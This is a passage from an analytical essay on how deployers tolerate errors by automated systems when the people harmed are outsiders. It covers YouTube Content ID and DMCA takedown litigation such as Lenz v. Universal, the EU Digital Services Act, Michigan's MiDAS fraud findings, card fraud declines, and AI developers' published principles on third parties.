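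Complaints, bad publicity and legal duties fit the threshold model because they raise c. If c rose by the uploader's loss, the deployer would make the same decisions as one that cared about her. For most home videos, c would only have to rise a little, because the uploader loses little.

But c depends on how much trouble the injured person can cause, which may have little to do with how badly she is hurt. A newspaper can embarrass Google over a delisted article the same day. A video maker with millions of subscribers can complain to all of them, and YouTube loses money if she leaves. De Chiara and colleagues cite a 2023 model by Feher in which a platform has an incentive to punish only creators who do little harm and bring in little profit. Someone who runs a small website about old radios may depend on search traffic as much as a newspaper does, but if Google wrongly delists one of his pages,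 he may not find out.

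## What has been tried to correct the system after deployment

Someone whose video is wrongly claimed can challenge the claim through the platform, sue, complain in public or, in the European Union, go to an outside dispute body. Any of these may get the video restored, but wrong claims will continue unless something also changes for the claimant or the platform, such as the deletion of a faulty reference file or a penalty large enough to deter careless claims.

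How much a penalty changes depends on how often anyone pays it. In the threshold model, where c is what a wrong claim costs the deployer,

increase in c = penalty × share of wrong claims that lead to it.

US law has had a penalty for false takedown notices since 1998, but courts have rarely imposed it.

### A kitchen video and eleven years in court

Section 512(f) of the US copyright statute imposes liability for damages on anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing, and it also covers false counter-notices. Its best-known test, *Lenz v. Universal Music*, began on 7 February 2007, when Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her two young children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". These facts come from the 2016 opinion of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

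Universal managed the rights in Prince's songs and had an assistant in its legal department search YouTube for them every day. He reported videos in which a song was recognisable and was the focus or filled a significant part of the video. Lenz had named the song in her video's title and asked her son on camera what he thought of the music, so the assistant added her video to a notice listing more than 200 videos. Unlike with most Content ID claims, a person had watched the video, but this didn't help Lenz because his guidelines did not mention fair use.

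YouTube told Lenz about the removal on 5 June. She sent a counter-notice two days later, but Universal objected that it lacked the required statement about perjury. She then found lawyers who would work for free and sent a second counter-notice on 27 June. This ordinary procedure restored her video by mid-July, about six weeks after she learned of the removal. On 24 July she sued Universal over how it chose what to report, and the case lasted until 2018.

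The appeals court held that fair use is a use the law authorises, and that a copyright holder must consider it before stating a good-faith belief that the law does not authorise the use. It rejected Universal's argument that fair use merely excuses an infringement, so a sender need not think about it beforehand. A sender who fails to consider fair use is liable, and the victim can recover nominal damages even without having lost money.

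But the court also held that the sender's belief only has to be sincere. A copyright holder that considers fair use and honestly reaches an unreasonable conclusion is not liable. Lenz could not rely on willful blindness either, because she would have had to show that Universal thought the video was probably fair use and deliberately avoided confirming it.

Judge Milan Smith dissented on this point. He thought a sender who knows it has not considered fair use also knows it has no basis for its statement, and that this should be enough for liability. His standard would make a large difference to automated notices, because a firm whose software sends thousands an hour seldom knows that a particular one is false, but does know whether anyone has looked at the pages.

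The majority left the position of such firms unclear. Its original opinion, from September 2015, had called computer algorithms "a valid and good faith middle ground" for handling large volumes of material. Internet & Technology Law's *The Dancing Baby Returns* points out that the court deleted this passage when it amended the opinion in March 2016. The court did not replace it with a statement that software can't consider fair use, so senders no longer had the earlier reassurance and still had no rule to follow.

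The EFF, which represented Lenz, called the result "virtually incoherent" because it requires a sender to consider fair use but gives the sender no incentive to learn what that involves. The Supreme Court declined to hear either side's appeal, and the parties settled before a jury could decide what Universal had believed.

The settlement terms are confidential, according to Courthouse News. Lenz said that Universal's review process had become "much better" and that under the new one she probably would not have needed the EFF. Her account is the best evidence that a lawsuit over a false notice changed a claimant's practice, but no figures support it, and Universal may have had other reasons to improve over eleven years. Plagiarism Today's *The Non-Legacy of the Dancing Baby Case* concludes that the case changed neither copyright law nor the practical problem of false notices. The conclusion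 about copyright law seems too harsh, since no federal appeals court had previously ruled on whether senders must consider fair use.

### Later lawsuits over false notices

People have occasionally won in court. Finnegan, a law firm, describes a case in which a federal court in California awarded Hotham and his co-plaintiff the costs of the lawsuit and compensation for the time they spent dealing with the notice. The court gave them nothing for damage to reputation, emotional distress or chilled speech, which might well be the larger losses for a video maker.

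Most claims end earlier. A judge in the Southern District of New York counted five decisions from that district that cited *Lenz*, three of which concerned section 512(f). In one, the court dismissed the claim because the complaint did not plausibly allege a misrepresentation. Another claim failed because all the evidence suggested that the sender had sincerely believed its notice.

Loeb & Loeb's *Mishiyev v. UMG Recordings, Inc* (2024) reports that the court accepted that sending a takedown notice without considering fair use is a misrepresentation, but treated a good-faith belief as a complete defence. The court added that Mishiyev's videos probably were not fair use anyway.

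In 2025 a California court sent a claim against a company called Kitchen Cube to trial, but the trial never took place, according to *512(f) Claim Sent to Trial (Which Didn't Happen)* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog. The same post covers a seller who relied instead on a Florida rule against interfering with someone else's business, after a copyright owner had sent notices to Amazon. The court held that the copyright owner was justified because it was exercising a legal right.

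Another 2025 ruling held that section 512(f) covers false allegations of infringement but not false claims of ownership, according to *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* (2025), also on Goldman's blog. If other courts follow it, someone who reports a video by falsely claiming to own its music could escape liability under that section. He would still have lied under penalty of perjury about his authority to act for the owner, but the post says that nobody has ever been prosecuted for perjury over this.

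A few rulings have gone the other way. *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* reports that the company Action Care got past the first stage of its lawsuit because the judge accepted wilful blindness as a form of knowledge. The judge thought a sender has to consider whether the similarities it complains about are protectable. This is close to what Judge Smith wanted, but a plaintiff who gets past the first stage is still far from winning.

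*Cordova v. Huneault* also survived an early challenge, but in that case the uploaders were the ones accused of lying. The complaint alleged that they claimed fair use in counter-notices because they knew a lawsuit would be too expensive for the other side. *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive* (2026), on Goldman's blog, expects few similar claims to survive, partly because these defendants had talked publicly about the legal standards that applied to them.

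Uploaders may even face more risk than senders. *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* (2026), on the same blog, raises this possibility after a New York decision in January. The post's author was confident about the law when he or she once sent a counter-notice to restore a document on Scribd, but thinks most people who understand the risks might sensibly put up with a bogus removal.

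The most recent setback came in September 2026, when a court ruled against Channel 781, a group of citizen journalists who had reused footage from the broadcaster WCAC. In *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026), EFF says it will appeal. It argues that WCAC gave fair use only cursory thought and apparently believed that people generally needed permission to reuse its footage. EFF is advocating for Channel 781, but if it has described the evidence correctly, WCAC's misunderstanding of copyright law helped protect the broadcaster from liability.

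If one wrong notice in a million led to a $25,000 judgment, c would rise by two and a half cents. To raise c by $20, the uploader's loss in the earlier example, one wrong notice in 1,250 would have to lead to such a judgment. Urban and colleagues estimated that 4.5 million requests in their six-month archive named the wrong work. At one in 1,250, those requests alone would have produced 3,600 successful lawsuits. Most suits over wrong notices would fail under the present standard, because a bot's mistake is not a knowing one.

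The legal formalities may still deter some people from sending a notice. In a small experiment summarised by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Oxford researchers posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which has long been in the public domain, and demanded its removal. A British internet provider complied without question, while an American one asked for the statements US law requires, including the one under penalty of perjury. The evidence is anecdotal because the experiment tested only one provider in each country, but it suggests that a warning can do some good even if nobody enforces it.

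### Changes to YouTube's own rules

YouTube can change its procedures for all uploaders at once, without going to court. In 2012 it added the appeal stage, where a claimant can no longer simply reinstate the claim. Uploaders won about 97,000 appeals in the second half of 2023. Those appeals and the 8.66 million disputes uploaders won in 2025 are the strongest evidence that correction works for individuals, and no court or regulator could handle nearly that many cases.

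Winning a dispute removes one claim. The reference file and the claimant's settings stay the same unless someone changes them, so a pianist who gets a claim on her Chopin recording removed may have to dispute another on her next recording.

YouTube announced in 2016 that it would hold advertising revenue during disputes. Before then, a claimant could collect the money while the dispute was open and profit even if it later dropped the claim. Holding the money removes that profit if the uploader disputes promptly, but the claimant still keeps the revenue from wrong claims that nobody disputes. If a claimant makes 1,000 wrong claims worth 70 cents each and uploaders successfully dispute five, it loses $3.50 and keeps $696.50.

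In 2019 YouTube began requiring claimants who filed manual claims to mark where in a video their material appeared, which made it easier to find and cut. YouTube then barred them from using manual claims to collect the income from videos with very short or unintentional uses of music, such as a song from a passing car, though they could still block those videos. This change to the settings protected people who would never have disputed a claim. But it did not apply to automatic claims, and no more than about five million of the roughly one billion claims in the second half of 2023 were manual.

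YouTube can also take away a rights holder's access to Content ID. Of all these measures, this could raise c the most, because a company that earns $1 million a year from claims could lose all of it. But YouTube mostly relies on disputes to find offenders, and the EFF argues that the only check on the system is video makers' willingness to dispute matches, which the system itself undermines. The threat is probably also weakest against the biggest claimants, because YouTube needs licences for their music.

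Deleting a bad reference file is less drastic and may often be enough, because it also releases the claims that nobody disputed. One well-founded complaint could therefore correct thousands of errors if YouTube's staff trace it to the file and delete the file, rather than only releasing the disputed claim.

### Replacing the song with an AI-made track

YouTube's newest tool is for uploaders who would rather replace claimed music than dispute the claim. On 3 November 2026, YouTube extended this AI music generator to creators in most countries outside the European Economic Area, after introducing it in the United States earlier that year. Rijo (2026) describes the process in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims*. An uploader whose video has an audio claim opens the "Replace song" tool and presses "Create", and YouTube generates four three-minute instrumental tracks.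 The uploader places one over the claimed segment and can loop it or adjust the volume. If no claimed audio remains, the claim disappears automatically.

The uploader can't describe the music she wants or ask for vocals, and she can't undo the edit. YouTube did not explain why it left out the European Economic Area.

This service is useful to someone who put a hit song behind a holiday video. The claim goes away in minutes, and the video can earn money again if the channel is eligible. It doesn't help the music teacher whose lesson is about the song. The pianist whose own Chopin recording was wrongly claimed could use it to clear the claim, but that would mean replacing her performance with machine-made background music.

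The tool makes giving way cheaper and leaves contesting a claim as expensive as before. Suppose a wrongly claimed video would earn another $30, the uploader has a two-thirds chance of winning a dispute, and the trouble of filing it is worth $5 to her. The options are

- dispute: 2/3 × $30 − $5 = $15;
- replace the song: $25, if the new version earns slightly less.

A creator who would have disputed a false claim before the song-replacement tool existed now replaces the song instead. The claimant loses the advertising money from that video, so false claims become slightly less profitable. But YouTube also loses a dispute that might have led it to a bad reference file, and its dispute rate looks a little better.

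### Going public

Many creators think public attention gets better results than filling in forms. For *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein collected 230 English-language videos, published from 2019 onwards, in which creators complained about copyright enforcement. They coded 135 before the results became repetitive. Creators discussed appealing in 74 of the coded videos, going public in 68, and getting other people to spread the message in 37. The music teacher Rick Beato said that "the only recourse is to go to Twitter".

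The study separates complaints about other creators from complaints about YouTube and large companies. Complaints about other creators enforce an unwritten rule, which one creator called a "handshake system", that creators should not make copyright claims against one another over clips, especially those used in reaction and commentary videos. These complaints can change how a creator uses copyright tools, because anyone who breaks the rule risks being shamed in front of the audience he depends on for a living. Record companies and professional fraudsters have less to fear from such shaming. Matt Lowne, who makes gaming videos, did not expect much from Sony because it had no real incentive to sort things out.

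Complaints addressed to YouTube mostly ask it to reverse a decision. Some of the 135 videos studied describe cases in which it did, but the researchers could not say how often this happens. The 2016 #WTFU campaign got YouTube's policy team to acknowledge the community's concerns, so public pressure can draw attention to more than a single video. But half of the videos had more than 50,000 views, and small creators generally need a larger channel to notice them or a video that happens to go viral. None of the videos addressed legislators, who could change the rules for everyone.

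Publicity worked quickly for Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician who recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports that the recording had drawn about 125,000 views on YouTube over four years. It disappeared in October 2026 after a company called Media Nov Records asked YouTube to remove it. Shokin had already discovered dozens of dance tracks that used her voice, because a sample company had been selling her recording without knowing it was hers. The sample company apologised and arranged to pay her royalties.

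She sent two counter-notices. YouTube refused both, writing in the second refusal that it was "unclear to us whether you have a valid reason", and told her to contact the copyright holder. Media Nov did not answer her emails, and its phone number did not seem to work.

Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) explains that the claimant's ten-business-day deadline for suing starts only if YouTube accepts the counter-notice. YouTube refused Shokin's, so Media Nov never had to sue or back down. YouTube refused two thirds of counter-notices in 2017, according to the EFF, and about three quarters in late 2023.

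Media Nov says it runs 500 YouTube channels. The ones that Gault's outlet, 404 Media, examined were full of repetitive electronic music and AI-generated pictures. The company says on its website that it goes back to 1996, but the Irish company register dates it to October 2025. Media Nov also advertises automated takedowns and AI that recognises its clients' music. Software may therefore have picked out Shokin's recording, but the company did not say which work in its catalogue had led to the complaint.

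TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) reports that two counter-notices had failed to get the video restored before 404 Media contacted Media Nov. The company then asked Shokin for proof that the recording was hers. Minutes later it withdrew the removal request, saying the video had "not generated revenue or received views". The video was back about 24 hours later.

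Media Nov insisted it was not giving up any rights and said it intended to take legal action. It mentioned an arrangement of the song that the composer Philip Koutev popularised in 1963. An arrangement of a traditional song can have its own copyright, so the song's age does not settle every question about the composition. But copyright in the arrangement would not make Shokin's recording Media Nov's property, and the company never explained what rights it held in Koutev's work.

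Suing over the false notice might not have helped her much. A court that followed the 2025 ruling on ownership could reject her claim to the extent that it rested on Media Nov lying about owning the music. The reporter put pressure on Media Nov and YouTube that the law had not, because both faced a damaging story. But there aren't enough reporters for this to be a general remedy. Withdrawing the notice also didn't by itself help anyone else whose recording Media Nov might have reported.

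### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives uploaders remedies that don't depend on publicity. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and more widely since February 2024. A platform that restricts an upload must give reasons and allow the uploader at least six months to file a complaint, free of charge. It can't leave the decision entirely to software.

These rules also cover restrictions on a person's ability to earn money from an upload. This could matter for Content ID, because Article 17 does little about diverted advertising income. It is less clear how the duty applies when the claimant, rather than the platform, decides the dispute.

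If the internal complaint fails, the uploader can go to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, and the platform doesn't have to follow its decision. If the uploader wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the uploader's reasonable expenses. A losing uploader doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. These cost rules make a challenge much less risky than a US counter-notice, but 90 days is a long time for a video that earns most of its money in two weeks.

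The Act also requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend the handling of notices from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones. The same rule applies to people who frequently file unfounded complaints against removals. Suspending the handling of a sender's future notices prevents errors rather than only repairing them.

Suspending senders of manifestly unfounded claims could be quite effective when one sender is responsible for much of the abuse. Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren studied requests to Google about 9,890 addresses on Israeli websites. Two thirds of the requests did not concern copyright infringement, and most of those came from a single abusive sender, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society reports. Suspending that sender would have removed much of the problem. The rule is much less likely to stop a record label from claiming a fifteen-second quotation in a lesson,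 because a debatable claim is not manifestly unfounded.

The Act's public database doesn't show how often platforms reverse copyright decisions. An older French survey gives some idea of how many people would use a complaint procedure. The Stanford centre summarises the results, which the French culture ministry published in 2020. A third of French internet users had shared other people's audio or video on platforms, and 13 percent of those had had an upload blocked. Of the people with a blocked upload, 58 percent had challenged the most recent block, and 56 percent of those challenges had succeeded. Multiplying these gives

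0.33 × 0.13 × 0.58 × 0.56 = 1.4 percent

of internet users, or more than 700,000 people who got an upload back.

That is much more encouraging than YouTube's low dispute rate, though the survey covered only blocks, and people may remember a block better if they fought it. Still, the survey suggests that many ordinary users act when they lose something they care about. By contrast, only 34 percent of people in Penney's survey about hypothetical notices said they would challenge a removal they believed was mistaken.

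Restoring an upload may not undo all the harm. The Stanford centre also describes a study of nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts whose owners posted 3.2 percent less after receiving copyright takedown requests. The researchers had not yet looked at what people stopped posting, and some of it may have been infringing. But if a wrong notice makes someone more cautious, restoring her post won't make up for the others she decided not to write.

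### An experiment with an outside dispute body

Researchers can't easily test whether an outside body would make platforms more careful, because real platforms don't assign the rules at random. In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) built a small version of notice and takedown in a laboratory at Tilburg University. They had 148 students play it for money in 2018 and 2019, in pairs, one as the platform and the other as the content creator. The instructions called them players A and B and did not mention copyright.

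In each round, the platform had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a way through. Half of the mazes did. The right answer was a takedown if there was a way through and keeping the material up if there wasn't. The creator had 30 seconds, because people usually know their own work better than a platform does.

The payments copied the incentives of the real system. A takedown cost the creator four tokens, whether or not it was right. Each time the platform wrongly kept something up, it added ten percentage points to its risk of losing everything it had earned in a set of five rounds. Wrongful takedowns carried no such risk. A creator could object for two tokens, but the objection had only a 25 percent chance of reaching the platform, which could then ignore it. Even if the platform always gave in, an objection would on average recover

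0.25 × 4 = 1 token,

which is half of what it cost.

About half of the students later played a second version with an outside body. If an objection failed, the creator could take the case further for another five tokens. A creator who won got eight tokens from the platform and also recovered the four lost in the takedown. Ignoring the chance that the platform would give in earlier, a creator who was right with probability r would gain from going all the way if

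r × (8 + 4) > 2 + 5, or r > 58 percent.

The fee was high enough to discourage guesses but low enough for creators who were fairly sure of their case. The outside body was a computer program that always gave the right answer.

| Last 15 rounds | No outside body | With outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's initial decisions that were wrong | 42% | 37% |
| Takedowns that creators objected to | 12% | 44% |
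| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| Platform's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

Without the outside body, the students gradually reproduced the problems of the real system. Platforms made more mistakes as they gained experience, and 72 percent of their later mistakes were wrongful takedowns. Creators objected less often once they learned that objecting was useless. With the outside body, creators objected to nearly half of all takedowns. They took their cases further in 90 of the 97 situations where they could, and won 58 times.

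Correct outcomes rose from 58 to 75 percent, a large and statistically significant increase that came mostly from creators overturning decisions. The overall fall in wrong initial decisions was too small to rule out chance. On easy mazes, platforms got 74 percent right at the first attempt, compared with 61 percent without the outside body, but they did no better on difficult ones. The threat of a fee apparently made platforms try harder, which helped only when 15 seconds was enough to find the answer. This suggests that a copyright dispute body might make a platform more careful about a public-domain sonata than about a disputed parody.

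The outside body did less for rights holders. The share of initial decisions in which the platform wrongly left material up rose from 12 to 18 percent, though the change narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the errors that remained at the end were presumably of this kind, since creators had almost no reason to complain about them and nobody else could, because the game had no player to represent the rights holder.

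Fiala and Husovec acknowledge how much their experiment simplifies. The dispute body in their game made no mistakes, unlike a real one, and its decisions were binding. The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act would have made such decisions binding, but the final law does not. The experiment also covers only creators who don't complain because they expect the platform to ignore them. It leaves out those who are afraid to complain, or whose video is worth less than the trouble of complaining.

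That last group could be very large when losses are as small as those from a typical Content ID claim. Suppose a platform has to pay $50 whenever an outside body overturns one of its decisions. Then c rises by $25 if creators get half of all wrong decisions overturned, but by only 25 cents if they get one in 200 overturned. Fiala and Husovec suggest letting users pass small cases cheaply to charities, which could bundle many of them. For Content ID, charging the claimant instead of the platform would probably also help, because the claimant decides the dispute.

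## Whether the same pattern appears in other automated systems

The copyright record suggests that organizations tolerate more errors from automated systems when the people harmed are not their customers, but evidence from one industry with unusual laws can't establish a general pattern. Two newer systems are based largely on copyright enforcement, with some rules changed, so they are a natural next comparison. Michigan's unemployment agency and the banks that issue payment cards are less closely related to copyright enforcement, and they differ in whether the people harmed could take their business elsewhere.

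### Likeness detection on YouTube

YouTube's likeness detection looks for videos in which AI imitates a real person's face. It "works similarly to Content ID", according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). A person enrols with a government ID and a short selfie video, which becomes the reference, and the software scans each new upload once for that face. YouTube started developing the tool in 2024 with the talent agency CAA, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). It opened the tool to all eligible creators aged 18 and over in May 2026. On 4 December it began adding singing voices, as Diab announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026).

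The biggest difference between likeness detection and Content ID is that YouTube, rather than the label, decides whether to remove a video. The person whose likeness was matched reviews the match before requesting removal. In deciding, YouTube considers whether the imitation is realistic, whether the uploader labelled it as synthetic, and whether it has value as parody or satire, among other things.

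YouTube says it can't determine fair use in copyright disputes, but it is willing to judge parody in likeness complaints. The legal questions differ, and there are presumably far fewer likeness complaints than Content ID claims. Still, this suggests that YouTube leaves copyright disputes to the claimant partly because of the cost of reviewing them, and not only because it lacks the facts.

Claimants also can't profit from careless likeness claims as they can from careless Content ID claims, because a likeness claim can block a video but can't divert its advertising revenue. Someone could still misuse the tool to suppress criticism. YouTube warns that the tool may also find genuine footage of enrolled people, which its privacy rules don't allow them to remove. A politician who enrols could get a list that mixes deepfakes with real news clips, and YouTube would have to catch any real clip he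 reported as fake.

In August 2026 YouTube announced four categories for disputing a likeness claim, which Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, describes. An uploader can say that

- the person gave explicit consent;
- the video is parody, satire or in the public interest;
- nobody altered the footage or made it with AI;
- the person doesn't appear in the video at all.

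A tribute singer whose natural voice resembles a star's would presumably choose the third. She would then have to convince YouTube that no AI was involved, which might be hard if she has only the finished recording. It is too early to know how often the voice software will make this mistake.

Likeness claims bring no strikes, and YouTube says they won't harm a channel's overall standing, according to Social Media Today. That removes much of the fear that surrounds copyright appeals, though YouTube still suspends accounts that violate people's privacy, according to its privacy guidelines. A wrongly accused uploader gets a more neutral judge than under Content ID, but Rijo points out that the announcement gave no deadline for reviewing disputes and didn't disclose whether a person reviews each one or how many succeed.

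The general claim can't explain these differences, because the same uploaders face both systems and are no more YouTube's customers under one than under the other. A better explanation may be that Content ID grew out of lawsuits and licensing talks with companies that wanted control and income, while nobody earns advertising money from a likeness claim.

### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a US law that also descends from copyright enforcement, deals with intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. That person, or a representative, can send the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that its publication was not consensual. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection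 regulator, began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026, and platforms risk penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC (2026). The agency applies the law to AI-made images as well as real ones.

The Act's notice, good-faith statement and legal protection for removing material all resemble the DMCA's. But the Act sets a fixed deadline instead of using the DMCA's "expeditiously", and complying is a duty rather than a condition of the safe harbour. It also leaves out two protections for the person who posted the material, because the sender doesn't have to swear to anything under penalty of perjury and there is no counter-notice. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, because it appeared to be unlawful, isn't liable to the person who posted it.

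The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't require platforms to offer an appeal, though they may. Critics have objected to this, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) records. The FTC's complaint site is for people whose intimate images stayed up, and the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells them to use it if 48 hours pass without a removal or a response. The site has no equivalent process for someone whose lawful photograph was removed.

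The incentives are even more lopsided than in copyright. Suppose a post earns the platform one cent, and one wrongful refusal in 1,000 leads to the full penalty. Refusing a valid request then costs about $53 on average, so the platform does better by removing the post unless the chance that the request is valid is below

$0.01 ÷ $53.09 = about 1 in 5,300.

Removing a reported intimate image is probably the right decision in most cases. The image can spread in hours and do lasting damage, whereas someone whose lawful picture is removed usually loses much less. If the two losses were $10,000 and $20, a platform that counted both should remove the image unless it was more than 99.8 percent sure that the request was bad. The removal deadline is therefore easier to defend than the lack of any review afterwards. Restoring images automatically, as the DMCA requires when the claimant doesn't sue,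 would be dangerous because the person who posted them could lie. But a human reviewer could check disputed removals while the image stayed down, which would help a news site or an adult performer whose own pictures had been reported.

The Act also complicates the general claim, because the person it protects is often an outsider. A woman may have no account on the site where her former partner posts her picture. Congress made platforms subject to penalties for leaving such pictures up, so they now have good reason to tolerate wrongly removing some of their own users' posts.

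| | Content ID | Likeness detection | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | Usually software, on the rights holder's settings | The person imitated, after reviewing the match | The person shown, or a representative |
| Who decides first | The claimant | YouTube | The platform, within 48 hours |
| What a wrong claim can earn | Advertising revenue | No revenue | No revenue |
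| Recourse for the uploader | Dispute, appeal, then counter-notice | Dispute in one of four categories | None in the Act |

### Fraud findings in Michigan

People who claim unemployment benefits can't switch to another agency. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether claimants had committed fraud, often without any staff involvement. The state had strong financial reasons to look for fraud. Its unemployment agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and an auditor had found that it might be failing to detect millions of dollars in overpayments, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

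People accused by the system had 30 days to contest the finding. Michigan Public (2016) reported that after that, the state could take their wages or tax refunds, up to four times the amount of the alleged fraud. The state's Auditor General found that many people had never received notice, and that only 8 percent of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal.

The best-known error rate is 93 percent. It comes from a first, partial review, in which the agency overturned 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to the Associated Press (2017). The complete review, finished that August, produced a lower figure. State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed:

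| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,100 reversals, or 70 percent of all the cases. The agency was reviewing its own work, but it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes. Cases with human involvement had a lower but still very high error rate of 44 percent, though the investigators may have received different kinds of cases.

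Most of these people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The software correctly identified the overpayments but treated them as fraud, much as a copyright system can make a wrong claim from a correct match. Wage records don't show intent, just as a fingerprint doesn't show why someone used a song. In other cases, the records were misleading because employers reported wages by the quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have done both at once.

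Michigan did what YouTube hasn't done, at least in public, and checked the decisions that nobody had challenged. Another 4,955 cases had gone through appeals, about 7 percent of the total. If 92 percent of those appeals succeeded, in line with the Auditor General's figure, an estimate based only on successful challenges would have been

0.07 × 0.92 = 6 to 7 percent,

when the review found that most findings were wrong. Roughly one wrong finding in eleven had reached an appeal. People missed their chance even though they stood to lose far more than the 70 cents or so at stake in an average Content ID claim. This doesn't mean that Content ID's true error rate is also ten times what its disputes suggest, since YouTube emails uploaders about claims and many of Michigan's claimants never heard from the state. It does show that a low challenge rate can coexist with a disastrous system.

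The agency was slow to correct the problem, and much of the pressure to do so came from outside. Claimants sued in 2015, and a Michigan congressman, Sander Levin, pushed for a review. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in August 2015, according to the State of Michigan (2017). But it took until January 2017 to agree, as part of a federal court case, to halt collections on earlier findings until staff had reviewed each one, the Associated Press (2017) reported. After the full review, it began refunding more than $20.8 million.

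Compensation for the other damage took much longer. According to Carr, people had lost homes to foreclosure, had cars repossessed and gone bankrupt. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the class action to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, and in 2022 it ruled that they could seek damages (State of Michigan, 2022). The parties then settled for $20 million, an average of about $6,700 for each of about 3,000 people before any legal fees. A court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after the first findings. Michigan replaced the computer system in November 2026 (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*).

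Michigan's system fits the general claim better than the two newer systems do. The agency gained from penalties, claimants couldn't leave, and the errors continued until outsiders challenged them. But there is no evidence that the agency would have built a better system for paying customers. It was short of money, and incompetence could explain much of what went wrong.

### Declined card payments

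When a bank's fraud software wrongly declines a card, the person affected is the bank's customer, who can complain, use another card or close the account. If being a customer matters, one would expect banks to measure these errors carefully and work to reduce them.

Banks have some reason to avoid declining genuine purchases. Suppose a $100 purchase costs the bank $100 if it is fraudulent, while declining a genuine one loses the bank a $2 fee. Under the threshold model used earlier for copyright claims, the bank would decline the purchase whenever the chance that it is genuine is below 100 ÷ 102, or 98 percent. Now suppose one in twenty wrongly declined customers abandons the card, and each is worth $400 to the bank. The average cost of a wrong decline rises to $22, and the threshold drops to 82 percent. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that being a customer protects someone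 from wrong declines only to the extent that they might leave.

Roy Wedge and colleagues offer some evidence in *Solving the False Positives Problem in Fraud Prediction* (2018) that banks track false alarms. They tested a new fraud model on 1.85 million card transactions from a large multinational bank. It produced 54 percent fewer false alarms than the bank's existing system and would have saved €190,000. These figures suggest that the bank could count its false alarms and estimate their cost.

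The same paper cites estimates that only one in five transactions flagged as fraud is fraudulent, and that about one customer in six had a valid payment declined in the previous year. If these estimates are even roughly right, banks accept many errors against their own customers. The share of wrong flags would be much higher than any plausible error rate for Content ID, though a false alarm is often easy to fix, since the customer may only have to confirm the purchase by text message.

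The contrast is therefore weak. One bank's data can't show what issuers do generally, and issuers rarely publish their rates of wrongful declines. Banks also have an advantage unrelated to caring about customers. Cardholders usually report fraudulent charges, so the bank eventually learns which approved payments were bad and can train its software on them. YouTube gets no such report when nobody disputes a claim against a lawful review. The four comparisons better support a narrower claim, that deployers tolerate errors that do them little harm. Being a customer helps when it makes an error harmful to the deployer, but a lawsuit, a regulator or an angry congressman can have the same effect when the error affects an outsider.

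### What AI developers write about outsiders

AI assistants increasingly act on people's behalf, so their mistakes can affect someone who never chose to deal with them, such as the recipient of a debt letter or the other side in a negotiation. Two leading developers have published documents about how they want their models to behave.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training them, distinguishes between the people Claude works for and everyone else. Claude should take instructions from the first group, which includes Anthropic, its business customers and users, and treat instructions from anyone else as information. It should also care about everyone its actions affect, and it should not harm or deceive third parties on behalf of those it works for.

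In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the equivalent document, around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and another is harm minimisation. Outsiders' interests are presumably considered mainly under harm minimisation and the boundaries, since a model usually follows the intent of the person giving it instructions.

Both documents go further than a Content ID settings page, which has no field for the uploader's losses. But YouTube also says it balances the needs of creators, rights holders and viewers, and labels have still collected all the revenue from a video with one minute of their music.

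Copyright enforcement is an imperfect guide to whether the AI developers will do better. Content ID carries out a record label's choice, so changing the setting changes the result. A language model can harm an outsider in a way that neither its developer nor its user chose, and there may be no setting to change. The lopsided liability in US copyright law is also unusual, and an AI developer may face no such imbalance or the opposite one. Finally, most wrong copyright claims do little harm and can be reversed, unlike a foreclosure in Michigan, so YouTube's tolerance of them is weak evidence of how a company would treat more serious errors.

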